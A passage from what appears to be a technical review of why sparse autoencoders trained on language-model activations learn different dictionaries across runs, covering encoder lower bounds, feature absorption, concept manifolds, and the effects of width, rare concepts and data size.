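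As noted earlier, a dimension d of order k log(m/k) is enough for a nonlinear solver such as basis pursuit, and order k² log m is enough for an encoder that computes each coefficient from a single inner product. Garg and colleagues also prove a lower bound for the encoder. If it must work for every k-sparse code, with an error below a fixed ε, then d must be at least of order

(k²/log k) log(m/k)

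To prove the lower bound, let bᵢ be the encoder direction for atom aᵢ. The inner product bᵢᵀaⱼ is how much atom j, when active with coefficient 1, changes the output for atom i. These numbers form an m-by-m matrix of rank at most d, with diagonal entries close to 1. A theorem by Noga Alon implies that such a matrix must have a large off-diagonal entry if its rank is too low. Garg and colleagues apply this theorem to every sufficiently large group of atoms, so each group contains two atoms that interfere with each other.

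Turán's theorem, a result about graphs, then implies that many pairs interfere, so some output i must have at least 2k other atoms that each change it by more than ε/k. At least k of these change it in the same direction. An input that activates those k atoms, with suitable signs, therefore produces an error greater than ε.

For m = 4096 and k = 40, using natural logarithms and ignoring constants, the solver needs about 185 dimensions. The two bounds for the linear encoder are about 2,000 and 13,000 dimensions. Pythia-160M has 768 dimensions, which is enough for the solver but not for the encoder.

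These figures are only order-of-magnitude estimates. The lower bound formally requires more than 5k³/ε² atoms, which is 1.28 million for k = 40 and ε = 0.5. The upper figure of 13,000 is larger than necessary, since 4096 perpendicular atoms would fit in 4096 dimensions. Still, k² log m equals 768 when k is about 10, which is consistent with the earlier estimate that TopK selects atoms reliably at k = 10 but not at k = 40.

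Garg and colleagues also show that a linear encoder can work even when the atoms are coherent, as long as each encoder direction is nearly perpendicular to every atom except its own. For example, suppose every atom is (cᵢ + 3u)/√10, where u and all the cᵢ are nearly perpendicular unit vectors. Any two atoms then have a cosine similarity of about 0.9, but an encoder direction along cᵢ is nearly perpendicular to the shared part u and to the other c vectors, so it responds almost only to atom i.

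The language model's next layer has a similar limitation, because it also takes inner products with its input. If that layer needs accurate values for individual features, the model may have to keep fewer than 40 features strongly active at once.

### Do trained SAEs reach an optimum?

Dorrell's optimality conditions offer a different kind of check. They test whether a trained SAE could be a local optimum of the ideal L1 problem, in which the codes do not have to come from an encoder. For two latents i and j whose atoms are at an angle θ, the condition is

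1 − cos θ ≤ (largest zⱼ on tokens where zᵢ = 0) / (mean of zⱼ over all tokens)

If the atoms are perpendicular, latent j's activation must be at least its overall mean on some token where latent i is inactive. If latent j is active only when latent i is, the right-hand side is zero, so the pair fails the condition unless the two atoms are identical.

Dorrell tested an L1-trained SAE with 24,576 latents on layer 8 of GPT-2 small, using about 65,000 tokens from OpenWebText, the SAE's training data set. About 3,700 latents were active often enough to test, and none of their 14 million ordered pairs failed. Dorrell also tested each of the 25 latents that came closest to failing against up to 100 others at once, and none of these failed either.

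This test is weak because a single token can be enough for a pair to pass. The condition is also necessary but not sufficient for a local optimum. Even if the SAE is at a local optimum, another run could reach a different one and also pass. The results therefore give no sign that this SAE stopped short of an optimum, but they don't show that its dictionary is unique.

The same SAE did worse on data unlike its training data. Dorrell applied it to activations from other layers of GPT-2. No pairs failed at layers 7 and 9, but 22 failed at layer 6 and 146 at layer 4. The unexplained share of the variance rose from 0.14 at layer 8 to 0.47 at layer 6 and 0.77 at layer 4. At layer 10 only three pairs failed, although the SAE's reconstructions were worse than predicting the mean.

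In layer 8 activations from other text, no pairs failed on English Wikipedia, but some failed on French and German Wikipedia and on computer code. For example, one latent responds to foreign words in English text. It is active almost everywhere in French text, so some latents for ordinary grammar are active only when it is. Even a true dictionary could fail this way on a data set where one of its atoms is almost always active.

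A second test checks whether the reconstruction errors still contain a pattern that the SAE should have captured, given the strength of its L1 penalty. Dorrell reports the result as a ratio, and a value above 1 is a failure. The ratio was between 0.19 and 0.35 on OpenWebText and on English, French and German Wikipedia, but between 1.0 and 1.9 on code. The clearest failure came from an SAE with only 768 latents. The pattern it missed distinguishes indentation from fragments of variable names, a distinction that matters much more in code than in the web text the SAE was trained on. The best dictionary for an SAE therefore depends on its training data as well as on the language model.

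## What happens when concepts overlap, nest or need several dimensions?

The uniqueness theorems rule out ties between equally good dictionaries by assuming that atoms occur in enough different combinations, but ordinary concepts can violate this assumption. Every Labrador is a dog, so a "Labrador" atom might never occur without a "dog" atom. Other concepts, such as the days of the week, form a cycle that no single direction can represent.

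### When one concept implies another

Let a₁ be the atom of a parent concept, such as "dog", and a₂ the atom of a child concept, such as "Labrador", which is active only when the parent is. Every support that contains the child also contains the parent, so intersecting supports cannot isolate the child. Peng and colleagues express the ambiguity as an identity, which holds for any number t:

z₁a₁ + z₂a₂ = (z₁ + t z₂)a₁ + z₂(a₂ − t a₁)

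When we multiply out the right-hand side, the two terms with t cancel, so a dictionary with a₂ − t a₁ in place of a₂ reproduces every input exactly. When t is positive, the new coefficients are also non-negative and are nonzero on the same inputs as before. The parent's new coefficient, z₁ + t z₂, is zero exactly when z₁ is zero, because z₂ is zero whenever z₁ is. The number of active atoms never changes, so a TopK rule does not favor one value of t over another.

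If a₁ and a₂ are perpendicular, the cosine similarity between the new and old child atoms is 1/√(1 + t²), which is 0.71 for t = 1 and 0.45 for t = 2. If one run learns the child atom with t = 0 and another learns it with t = 2, their similarity falls below the usual threshold of 0.7 and the child counts as a disagreement, even though both latents respond to the same inputs. Song and colleagues found two "yellow" latents that responded to the same word but had rather different atoms, which may be an example of this.

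The data determine the parent's atom, a₁, because some inputs have "dog" without "Labrador", which isolates a₁. For the child, the data determine only when it is active and which plane its atom spans with the parent's.

An L1 penalty breaks the tie. If both coefficients equal 1, the L1 norm is 2 at t = 0, about 3.41 at t = 1, and about 1.41 at t = −1, where the parent's coefficient is zero. The penalty thus favours negative values of t, which are possible as long as z₁ + t z₂ never falls below zero. Runs trained with an L1 penalty might therefore learn the same atom for the child, but that atom would be a mixture of "Labrador" and "dog". This could be one reason why L1-trained SAEs agreed more than TopK SAEs in the experiments on GPT-2.

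### Why broad features split or disappear

Researchers have often seen such mixtures in trained SAEs. In feature splitting, a small SAE has one latent for a broad concept such as mathematics, while a larger SAE has separate latents for geometry and topology. In feature absorption, a latent for words that start with S stays inactive on "short", which has its own latent.

Dorrell explains both with the optimality condition described earlier, which a parent and child cannot meet unless their atoms are identical. The identity gives a short way to see why. Take a small negative t, equal to −ε. The parent's coefficient falls by εz₂. The child's atom becomes longer by a factor of about 1 + ε cos θ, where θ is the angle between the two atoms, so rescaling it to unit length raises the child's coefficient by εz₂ cos θ. The L1 norm therefore changes by

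−ε(1 − cos θ)z₂

which is a saving at every angle except zero. On a finite data set there is always room for a small enough step, because the parent's coefficient is positive wherever the child is active.

If the two coefficients always have the same ratio, the saving continues until the parent's coefficient reaches zero on every input with the child. The "dog" latent is then off for Labradors, and the "Labrador" atom includes the dog direction, which is called absorption. Absorption also benefits a TopK SAE, because it can represent a Labrador with one active latent instead of two. If every breed gets its own latent, the broad feature has split. Dorrell shows that such mutually exclusive categories satisfy the optimality condition when their atoms are perpendicular and some inputs belong to none of them. Absorption is the same arrangement with an extra category for dogs whose breed has no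 latent.

Peng and colleagues reach a similar picture by considering how many latents an SAE has available for a family of concepts. Suppose a "pet" atom always occurs with either a "dog" atom or a "cat" atom. With one latent, the best direction is mostly "pet", with a little "dog" and "cat". With two latents, the best choice is "pet plus dog" and "pet plus cat", so no single latent is active for all pets. Three latents are enough to represent the three atoms separately, up to the identity above. Too small a k has much the same effect as too few latents, because combining atoms also reduces the number of latents that must be active for each input.

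Combined atoms of this kind appeared in an SAE with 2,048 latents trained on a text-embedding model from Google. The atom for the prefix "ab" was roughly 0.85 times an "ab" direction plus 0.36 times a direction for the letter "a". The latent for "a" itself responded to only 24 percent of the "ab" examples. Both directions came from a much larger SAE, so this decomposition depends on that SAE having found the right atoms.

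Under an L1 penalty, splitting can continue as the dictionary grows much larger. If an input activates two atoms, a single atom pointing at the input reproduces it with a smaller L1 norm, because a straight line is shorter than a detour. Dorrell shows that, with enough latents and a weak penalty, the best dictionary has one atom for each ray from the offset b that contains data. A 30-latent dictionary trained on a cross-shaped data set in the plane used only four latents, one for each arm. Language-model activations probably lie on an enormous number of rays, so wider SAEs should keep finding finer categories.

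These pressures push every run in the same direction, so they do not by themselves make runs disagree. But an SAE may have too few latents to represent all the children separately, and the seed could then determine which ones get their own.

### A concept that fills a plane

Suppose a concept's contribution to the activation can be any point on a circle of radius 1, and all points are equally common. Three atoms on the circle, at 0, 120 and 240 degrees, divide the plane into three wedges, and each point is a non-negative combination of the two atoms that border its wedge. For example, the point at 60 degrees is the sum of the atoms at 0 and 120 degrees. Three atoms can therefore reconstruct the whole circle with at most two active at a time.

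Rotating all three atoms by 60 degrees gives another dictionary that does this equally well, with atoms at 60, 180 and 300 degrees. Each original atom is 60 degrees from its nearest counterparts, so the best match has a cosine similarity of 0.5. The L1 norm of the codes averages about 1.65 for both dictionaries and for every rotation between them. An L1 penalty therefore does not help to choose between them, and neither does more data.

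The measured disagreement depends on whether the score ignores sign. The turned atoms are the opposites of the original ones, so the two dictionaries match perfectly under absolute cosine similarity. The lowest score under that measure is 0.87, at a turn of 30 degrees. But a ReLU latent cannot replace its opposite, because the two are active on different parts of the circle.

The number of atoms matters even more. If a run has n evenly spaced atoms on the circle, no turn can move them more than 180/n degrees from the nearest original atom:

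| Atoms on the circle | Average L1 norm of exact codes | Lowest possible best-match cosine |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.65 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 1.27 | 0.71 |
| 8 | 1.05 | 0.92 |
| 24 | 1.01 | 0.99 |

If two runs each had four or more atoms evenly spaced around the circle, their atoms would pass the 0.7 threshold however one set was rotated relative to the other. A circle can explain latents with no counterpart only if an SAE has very few atoms on it or spaces them unevenly. Runs have much more freedom to differ when a concept fills more dimensions. In a 20-dimensional subspace, an SAE would need thousands of atoms to ensure that every direction was within 45 degrees of one.

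### Curved concepts in Llama 3.1 8B

Language models seem to represent some concepts as curves and surfaces. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 3.1 8B sets of prompts that varied in one respect, such as the day, the year or the temperature, and examined the activations at layer 19. Days formed a circle, years a helix, and colours a bowl-shaped surface. These shapes affect the model's output. When the researchers gradually moved an activation from the centre of the Wednesday group toward the Thursday group, the model's next-word probabilities also changed smoothly.

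They treat each activation as a sum of points from a few such manifolds (smooth low-dimensional shapes). Ordinary sparse coding is the special case in which every manifold is a ray. An SAE captures a manifold if one small, fixed group of atoms reconstructs all of it, with no more atoms than the dimension of the subspace the manifold lies in, which is two for a circle. Otherwise the SAE tiles the manifold, with different latents active on different parts. Tiling can be shattering, where the parts hardly overlap, or dilution, where many redundant latents overlap and no small group is enough to reconstruct the manifold.

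Their subspace theorem gives three conditions for capture: r atoms span the r-dimensional subspace of the manifold, the mutual coherence of the whole dictionary is below 1/(2r − 1), and the SAE's reconstruction error on the manifold is at most ε. Under these conditions, an idealised solver's codes reconstruct the manifold from those r atoms alone, with an error of order ε. As in the earlier argument about noise, two codes with nearly the same reconstruction must be close to each other when coherence is low. The solver's code therefore puts little weight on atoms outside the group, and dropping them adds little error.

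The coherence condition is the classical guarantee k < (1 + 1/μ)/2 with r in place of k, and trained SAEs with nearly opposite atoms fail it. A ReLU SAE has a further problem because its coefficients can't be negative, so two atoms can't reach every point of a circle around the origin. With non-negative coefficients, covering all r dimensions takes at least r + 1 atoms, and by the Welch bound, r + 1 atoms in r dimensions have a coherence of at least 1/r. For r ≥ 2, this is above the theorem's limit of 1/(2r − 1).

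Even when the theorem applies, it doesn't determine the atoms. Any r atoms work if they span the subspace and keep the coherence low enough, so two runs could capture the same manifold with different atoms.

Bhalla and colleagues tested SAEs on synthetic data with 48 manifolds in 128 dimensions, four of them active at a time. The SAEs captured the manifolds best at an intermediate k. With a smaller k they shattered the manifolds, and with a larger k they diluted them. The researchers then trained five types of SAE on Llama, with 32,768 or 65,536 latents. For each manifold, they added latents one at a time, each time choosing the one that explained the most remaining variance. The explained variance levelled off only when the group had far more latents than the manifold's subspace had dimensions, which indicates dilution. On the years helix, some latents followed the last digit and so were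 active once every ten years, while others followed the decade.

They argue that this explains seed instability, because many different bases or tilings can represent the same manifold equally well. The argument is plausible, but real manifolds may allow fewer equally good choices than a uniform circle does. The days of the week form seven clusters, and many SAE latents responded mainly to one day. If each day has its own atom, one active latent can represent it, which would no longer be true if the atoms were rotated. A continuous quantity such as temperature probably comes closer to having many equally good dictionaries.

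### How many latents can one manifold use?

An SAE with an L1 penalty can lower its loss by tiling a circle more finely, as the falling norms in the table show. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) observed this in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, where they trained ReLU SAEs on points from a circle. As the number of latents rose from 4 to 8 to 24, each latent was active on a shorter arc, and the loss kept falling slightly.

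They worry that common manifolds may use up latents that could have represented rarer concepts. In their model, training divides latents among features. The i-th most common feature has a frequency proportional to i^−(1+α), and giving it n latents reduces its loss to n^−β. When β is small, adding latents keeps reducing the loss even after a feature has many. If β is greater than α, the number of features with at least one latent grows in proportion to the SAE's width m. If β is smaller than α, it grows only as m^((1+β)/(1+α)), so the average number of latents per feature keeps rising. In a simulation with α = 0.5, where only the most common feature was a manifold and its β was very small, an SAE with 100 million latents represented only 3 million features.

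Nobody knows whether this happens in real SAEs, because α and β are unknown for language-model activations. Michaud and colleagues also found that tiling stopped early when the data's distance from the origin varied between 0.5 and 2, and extra latents soon stopped helping. This is probably because the one-pass encoder gives each latent a fixed threshold. A latent that responds at distance 0.5 must have a threshold below 0.5, so at distance 2 it is active at least 75 degrees to either side of its direction. It therefore cannot be confined to a short arc at every distance.

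The model does not cover the effect of seeds. If manifolds do absorb many latents, they could raise or lower agreement between runs. Fine tilings of a circle would match well from run to run, but in a subspace with many dimensions, even a large group of atoms could point in different directions each time.

### Do unstable latents share a subspace?

If runs learn different axes for the same subspaces, their unstable latents should span the same region even though the atoms differ. Gerasimov and colleagues tested this on the 96 GPT-2 runs they had used to measure how often each latent reappears.

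They first estimated how many dimensions the atoms occupy, using the effective rank. It is based on the singular values of the matrix of atoms, which measure how much the atoms extend along each of a set of perpendicular directions. If the singular values are scaled to add up to 1 and called p₁, p₂ and so on, the effective rank is

exp(−Σ pᵢ log pᵢ)

This equals r when the atoms extend equally along r directions, and is lower when they favour some of those directions. For unstable latents it was 0.59 to 0.65 of d, depending on the cutoff, compared with about 0.80 of d for equally large sets of stable latents. With d = 768, that is roughly 450 to 500 dimensions for the unstable latents and 620 for the stable ones.

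They then took the top r directions from one run's unstable atoms and measured how much of the squared length of another run's unstable atoms lay in the subspace spanned by those directions. They report that the subspace from one run closely approximates those from the others.

Subspaces this large would overlap heavily by chance. A random r-dimensional subspace of a d-dimensional space contains, on average, r/d of any vector's squared length. With d = 768, that is 59 percent for r = 450 and 65 percent for r = 500. The evidence is more convincing at small r, since 50 random dimensions would contain only 6.5 percent. But even there, a high overlap could arise because SAE atoms in general favour certain directions. It would be more informative to test whether one run's unstable subspace fits another run's unstable atoms better than it fits that other run's stable atoms. Gerasimov and colleagues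 describe a random baseline only for their synthetic data.

Another of their results is harder to attribute to chance. They trained a linear classifier to recognise the unstable atoms of one run, and it did almost as well on other runs, with F1 scores of about 0.67 to 0.73, where 1 is perfect. Calling every atom unstable would score only about 0.2. Unstable atoms therefore have something in common across runs, but this does not show that they span the same subspace, because a linear classifier relies on a single direction.

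A shared subspace would not be enough to explain the instability either, because sparse codes can determine a dictionary of many atoms within 450 dimensions, just as they can within 768. Different dictionaries fit equally well only if the codes fill the subspace, as combinations of two atoms fill a plane. Many small subspaces of that kind could add up to 450 dimensions, but we cannot tell from the effective rank whether they do.

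### A synthetic test of the explanation

To show that the mechanism can work, Gerasimov and colleagues built a dictionary of 100 atoms in 32 dimensions. Eighty atoms pointed in general directions, and the other 20 lay in one plane. Each data vector was the sum of eight randomly chosen atoms. TopK SAEs recovered the 80 general atoms almost perfectly in every run. Latents for the 20 atoms in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. Still, the subspaces those latents spanned were clearly more similar across runs than random subspaces.

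This is close to a tie but not an exact one. About 34 percent of the data vectors contain exactly one atom from the plane and seven others. If a run replaces the plane's atoms with different ones, such a vector generally needs two of the new atoms. That makes nine in total, one more than k, which was 8, so the true dictionary fits these vectors better. The researchers used such vectors to recover some of the missing atoms. They selected inputs on which just one unstable latent was active, subtracted the contributions of the other latents, and clustered what remained. The cluster centres were much closer to the true atoms than the original latents had been. The method required knowing how many atoms to look for, and retraining the encoder afterwards did not improve reconstruction.

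Turning the axes within the plane also cannot explain all of the instability. Non-negative codes can reach every point of a plane only if the atoms surround the origin. Any such set contains a match of 0.7 or better for at least about half of the directions in the plane, so a latent in the plane should reappear at least half the time. A rate of one quarter suggests that some learned atoms point partly or wholly outside the plane. Gerasimov and colleagues say that their results do not prove that every unstable latent in a real SAE arises this way.

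### What can the data still determine?

When individual atoms are ambiguous, we can compare runs in other ways. For nested concepts, the natural choice is to match latents by the inputs on which they are active. Peng and colleagues prove that this can work for families with one parent and two children, where exactly one child is active whenever the parent is. The SAE must have the right k and a loss within a constant factor of the best possible. If a family is common enough compared with the families the SAE has no room for, each of its three concepts has a latent that is active on almost exactly the right inputs. Because of the identity, the theorem cannot also guarantee the directions of the atoms.

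It assumes that the child's coefficient can be large compared with the parent's, which rules out absorption. If the parent's coefficient is always at least as large as the child's, the identity with t = −1 gives another non-negative code. In that code the parent's coefficient can be zero on some of the child's inputs, so the active sets are ambiguous too.

For concepts that fill several dimensions, we can compare subspaces or whole groups of atoms. Bhalla and colleagues made a similar comparison between SAEs of different types. The atoms matched poorly, and so did the codes on random text. On inputs from a single manifold, however, the codes gave very similar arrangements of the points. Some similarity is unavoidable, because any SAE that reconstructs the points accurately must preserve their arrangement. The comparison also did not isolate the effect of the seed.

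We have to find groups before we can compare them, and the angles between atoms are a poor guide. Atoms that capture a plane may be perpendicular, and those on distant parts of a manifold may point in very different directions. Bhalla and colleagues look at which latents are active together. They fit an Ising model, a statistical model from physics that estimates how strongly each pair of latents is linked after accounting for all the others. Latents that jointly span a manifold tend to be active together, while those that tile it tend not to be, so strong positive or negative links indicate a group. On Llama, this recovered groups for temperature, colours and political bias without any labels. The researchers still consider the method unreliable because many latents respond to a mixture of things.

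Peng and colleagues doubt that manifolds require a different theory. They show that ordinary one-dimensional atoms can produce curved shapes if their coefficients are correlated, and that small sets of SAE latents reproduce the shapes formed by dates and colours. On this view, a manifold is a pattern in how atoms occur together. Its atoms could still be identifiable, but only if they also occur in other inputs in combinations not found on the manifold.

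## How do dictionary width, rare concepts and training length affect agreement?

Nested and multidimensional concepts can leave an SAE without a single best dictionary. But even if the activations came from one true dictionary that could be identified from the data, runs could still disagree. The SAE might have too many or too few latents, some atoms might be too rare to learn, or training might end too soon. These problems have different remedies, so it matters which one an experiment has found.

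### Conditions for agreement

A theorem by Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, separates the possible causes. Let L(θ) be the average loss of an SAE with weights θ over all possible activations, and let L* be the lowest value it can take. Training measures the loss only on a sample. Let σ be the largest difference between the sample loss and L(θ) for any weights, and let τ be the amount by which training stops short of the lowest possible sample loss. The trained SAE, θ̂, then satisfies

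L(θ̂) ≤ L* + 2σ + τ

The sampling error counts twice because the sample can make the trained SAE look better than it is and the best SAE look worse.

Now let Δ(ε) be the smallest excess loss of any SAE whose directions differ from the best ones by at least ε, after matching. If

2σ + τ < Δ(ε)

then the trained SAE's directions must lie within ε of the best ones, and two such runs lie within 2ε of each other.

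Having little data makes σ large. Stopping training early or getting stuck in a worse minimum makes τ large. If different dictionaries tie, Δ(ε) is zero for some ε, and no amount of data or training can satisfy the inequality.

Ghosh and colleagues assume that σ and τ shrink to zero as the sample grows, and that Δ(ε) is positive for every ε. Under these assumptions, an SAE trained on a random fraction of the data converges to the same directions as one trained on all of it. By the same argument, two SAEs trained from different seeds also converge to the same directions. The theorem doesn't establish whether real SAEs meet the assumptions, but we can use it to work out what an experiment has to hold fixed to identify a cause.

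### Too many latents or too few

Nobody knows how many atoms a language model's activations would need, so an SAE almost certainly has the wrong number of latents. Song and colleagues tested the effect of this mismatch on synthetic data with k = 8, 50,000 data vectors and equally common atoms. With 160 latents for 80 true atoms, the mean matched cosine was 0.95 between learned and true atoms, but 0.77 between runs. With 80 latents for 800 true atoms, it was 0.75 between learned and true atoms and 0.60 between runs.

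Surplus latents reduce agreement because each run can use them differently. Suppose an SAE has three latents for two perpendicular true atoms, a₁ and a₂. One run learns a₁ twice and a₂ once, and another learns a₁ once and a₂ twice. Both runs recover both atoms, so each has a recovery score of 1. But matching the runs with each other pairs the spare copy of a₁ with the spare copy of a₂, so their agreement is (1 + 1 + 0)/3, or 0.67. Song and colleagues call this selection ambiguity. They saw such copies in an SAE with 160 latents for 40 true atoms, where far more than 40 latents were close to a true atom.

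The two scores also cover different latents. With 160 latents for 80 atoms, the recovery score averages only the 80 best matches, while the agreement score averages all 160. If those 80 latents each have a cosine similarity of 0.95 with their true atoms, and their errors are unrelated between runs, their agreement should be about 0.95², or 0.90. The other 80 would need to average about 0.64 for the overall agreement to be 0.77. Most of the disagreement therefore probably comes from the 80 extra latents.

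Two runs that disagree badly can't both have recovered A if their dictionaries have exactly as many latents as A has atoms. With surplus latents, both dictionaries may contain every atom of A and still disagree badly. More data would not make the surplus latents agree, because they can do little to reduce the loss once a dictionary contains all the true atoms, and Δ(ε) is close to zero.

When a dictionary has too few latents, runs can also disagree because they learn different atoms. If all 800 atoms are equally common and there are only 80 latents, no set of 80 atoms has much advantage over another. Two runs that each learned a random 80 perfectly would share only eight on average. In practice, a latent can also represent a mixture of several atoms, and the mixtures can differ between runs.

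The scores for the small SAE are less informative than they look. In a similar experiment in 20 dimensions, Song and colleagues found a recovery score of 0.74 and an agreement score of 0.62, both only slightly better than chance. In so few dimensions, the closest of 800 random atoms to any given direction typically has an absolute cosine similarity of about 0.67, and two unrelated dictionaries of 80 atoms would score a little over 0.5 after matching.

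Another version of that experiment supports this reading. It divided the 800 atoms into 100 clusters of eight and built each data vector from all eight atoms of a single cluster, with Gaussian coefficients, so the data could not determine the atoms individually. The recovery score was still 0.75, and agreement rose slightly, to 0.67.

### Common and rare concepts in one SAE

A few concepts are very common in real text, and most are rare. To imitate this, Song and colleagues divided 800 atoms into ten clusters of 80 and made each cluster's probability inversely proportional to its rank. They trained SAEs with 80 latents and matched each latent to a true atom.

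The number of latents matched to a cluster grew roughly as the cluster's probability to the power 1.34. By that formula, the most common cluster, with 34 percent of the data, gets about 36 latents, while the least common, with 3.4 percent, gets fewer than two. The exponent stayed between about 1.26 and 1.46 when the frequencies were more unequal, and the SAE always recovered common clusters better than rare ones.

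Song and colleagues conclude that a single SAE can have a surplus of latents for common concepts and a shortage for rare ones. This experiment can't show a surplus, because the SAE has only as many latents as one cluster has atoms. Their larger synthetic model could show one, because its 400,000 atoms are divided into 50,000 clusters of eight. If latents in that model followed the same rule with an exponent of 1.4, the most common cluster would get about 76 of an SAE's 1,000 latents for its eight atoms, while clusters beyond about the 110th would get less than one each.

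In the larger model, frequently active latents agreed better between runs than rarely active ones. The relationship was weak with 80 or 160 latents and stronger with 1,000 or 10,000. This fits the earlier scores, in which having too many latents reduced agreement less than having too few.

However, the larger model again uses k = 8 with eight atoms per cluster, so each cluster's atoms always occur together and the data don't determine them. Some of the agreement on common clusters may reflect only crowding, because two unrelated sets of 76 directions in the same eight-dimensional subspace would have a mean matched cosine of roughly 0.75. The model therefore shows that common concepts can produce more similar latents, but it doesn't show that the SAEs have found the true atoms.

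### Which atoms must every good run recover?

Peng and colleagues prove a more general result about common concepts, which they call the recovery principle. Let pᵢ be the probability that atom i is active on an input, and number the atoms from most to least common. For a dictionary with m atoms, let T(m) be the combined frequency of the atoms that don't fit:

T(m) = pₘ₊₁ + pₘ₊₂ + …

The theorem guarantees recovery of every atom with

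pᵢ ≥ C · T(m)

Here an atom is recovered if some latent has nearly the same direction and is active on nearly the same inputs. The constant C depends on how close the match has to be, but not on m or the true number of atoms.

A dictionary of the m most common atoms reconstructs an input perfectly unless the input contains a rarer atom. This happens with probability at most T(m), so the dictionary's loss is at most of order T(m). A dictionary without a good version of atom i makes errors on a fixed share of the inputs that contain atom i, which adds a loss of order pᵢ. If pᵢ is much larger than T(m), this second dictionary can't be close to the best one.

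The harder part of the proof is ruling out a dictionary that reconstructs the inputs from one true support by using many different sets of latents. The RIP's lower bound prevents the best set from changing too much between nearby inputs. Peng and colleagues use this to find a region where a single set of latents reconstructs all the inputs. That set must span nearly the same subspace as the atoms in the true support. Intersecting such subspaces then isolates the individual atoms, as in Hillar and Sommer's proof.

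The guarantee covers any dictionary whose loss is within a constant factor of the best possible for its size. Two runs that both get this close must therefore share the common atoms, whatever their seeds. But the theorem assumes that training gets this close, with unlimited data, exact sparsity and the correct k. It also assumes that, for every pair of atoms, each appears without the other reasonably often in the inputs.

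Suppose frequencies follow a power law, with pᵢ proportional to 1/i². Then T(m) is approximately proportional to 1/m, and the condition becomes i ≤ √(m/C). Even if C were 1, the theorem would guarantee 64 atoms for an SAE with 4,096 latents and 362 for one with 131,072. The number of guaranteed atoms grows with width, but their share of the dictionary falls from 1.6 to 0.3 percent between these two widths. For any exponent α > 1, the number grows as m^(1−1/α).

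This could help reconcile the theorem with Paulo and Belrose's finding that wider SAEs agree less. A wider SAE can share more latents with another run even if those make up a smaller percentage of its latents.

The guarantee is much weaker when rare atoms occur more often. If pᵢ is proportional to 1/i, as in the ten-cluster experiment, T(m) is proportional to log(M/m), where M is the number of true atoms. With C = 1, the SAE would then need at least 37 percent as many latents as there are true atoms for the theorem to guarantee recovery of even the most common atom. Peng and colleagues found that SAEs trained on simulated data recovered far more atoms than the theorem guarantees, so the bound is probably loose.

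The principle also suggests why rare atoms are unstable. If leaving out an atom raises the loss by only about pᵢ, a training error of that size is enough to lose the atom. For an atom active on one input in a million, that error is very small.

### Do the same atoms persist in text embeddings?

Peng and colleagues tested the recovery principle on two text-embedding models, Nemotron and one from Google's Gemini family. An embedding model represents a whole passage as one vector, here with 3,072 or 4,096 dimensions. The researchers trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents on embeddings of 90 million texts.

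If larger SAEs keep the atoms that smaller ones learn, many latents in a small SAE should have a match in every larger one. For SAEs with 4,096 latents, 72.6 percent of the atoms on Gemini and 69.4 percent on Nemotron had a match of at least 0.7 in all five larger SAEs. Matching by activation correlation instead, with the same threshold, gave 59.7 and 66.4 percent. More common latents were more likely to persist, as the theorem predicts.

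Some concepts disappeared as the SAE grew and then returned. The latent for words starting with "a" was active on 96 percent of the "ab" examples in the SAE with 512 latents, inactive on most of them in the one with 2,048 because of the absorption described earlier, and active on 95 percent in the one with 131,072. The decline did not occur when the researchers gave the smaller SAEs the same k as the largest ones, so the main cause seems to have been too small a k rather than width itself.

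The researchers also trained SAEs with 16,384 latents on five different selections of the data, some of which had no data sets in common. Any two of these SAEs shared between 26 and 59 percent of their atoms. Principal component analysis on the same selections gave directions that overlapped by at most 15 percent, and usually by about 1 percent. Similarity in the data alone therefore does not easily explain the overlap between SAEs.

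These results are encouraging, but they don't show how much of the remaining disagreement comes from the change in data and how much from the seed. Separating the two would require several SAEs trained with the same width and data but different seeds. Embeddings of whole texts may also behave differently from the activations inside a language model, which Peng and colleagues leave for later work.

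### How much data do stable atoms need?

Ghosh and colleagues measured how the atoms change with the amount of training data. They trained SAEs on activations from 5, 25 or 50 million tokens and compared each with a reference SAE trained on 500 million. They used Paulo and Belrose's strict definition of a shared latent, which compares encoder directions as well as atoms. The table gives the percentage of latents that met this definition.

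| Language model | SAE | 5M tokens | 25M tokens | 50M tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | BatchTopK | 2% | 17% | 29% |
| Gemma-2-2B | ReLU | 28% | 41% | 47% |
| Qwen3-8B | BatchTopK | 1% | 9% | 18% |
| Qwen3-8B | ReLU | 19% | 25% | 30% |
| Pythia-160M | BatchTopK | 2% | 8% | 15% |
| Pythia-160M | ReLU | 24% | 29% | 32% |

BatchTopK is a variant of TopK that applies the sparsity limit to a whole batch of inputs, so some inputs can use more than k latents and others fewer.

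Reconstruction quality changed much less. The researchers measured how well Gemma predicts the next token when reconstructions replace its activations, on a scale where 1 means no loss of performance and 0 means performance as bad as setting the activations to zero. A BatchTopK SAE with 16,384 latents and k = 80 scored 0.979 after training on 5 million tokens, 0.985 after 25 or 50 million, and 0.987 after 500 million.

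The improvement is larger than it looks on this scale, because the shortfall from 1 fell by more than a third between 5 and 500 million tokens. But the shortfall barely changed between 50 and 500 million, even though 71 percent of the latents still had no strict match. So SAEs can have quite different atoms but almost the same effect on the language model. If the training loss is similarly flat, Δ(ε) is small even for large differences between dictionaries, and σ and τ have to be even smaller to guarantee that runs agree.

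It is tempting to conclude that scarce data cause much of the disagreement between seeds, but there are three difficulties.

The smaller runs may also have had less training. Ghosh and colleagues write that they kept the number of optimisation steps fixed, but also that they used each selected activation only once. At 2,048 activations per step, 5 million tokens last about 2,400 steps and 500 million last about 244,000. If no activation was reused, the 5-million-token run took about a hundredth as many steps as the 500-million-token run, and either σ or τ could explain the result.

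The runs also seem to have shared a seed. In two of the three matched pairs that the paper describes, the latents have the same number in both SAEs, which would be extremely unlikely if the SAEs had started from different random weights. Some latents may therefore match because neither run moved them far from their common starting point. This could be one reason why ReLU SAEs, which often have many dead latents, already matched the reference fairly well at 5 million tokens. However, latents that start out the same can still learn different concepts. In one of the same-numbered pairs, latent 2782 responded to the word "average" in the SAE trained on less data and to mathematical formatting in the reference.

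Finally, the experiment did not compare two SAEs trained on the full 500 million tokens with different seeds. A match of 29 percent would be close to the limit if two such runs shared only 35 percent of their latents, but far below it if they shared 90 percent.

### Does longer training make runs agree?

Repeating the same data can separate the length of training from the amount of data. Liu did this in a small experiment in *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning*, a 2026 workshop paper. The SAEs were trained on the 128-dimensional activations of a small transformer that was itself trained on arithmetic modulo 113.

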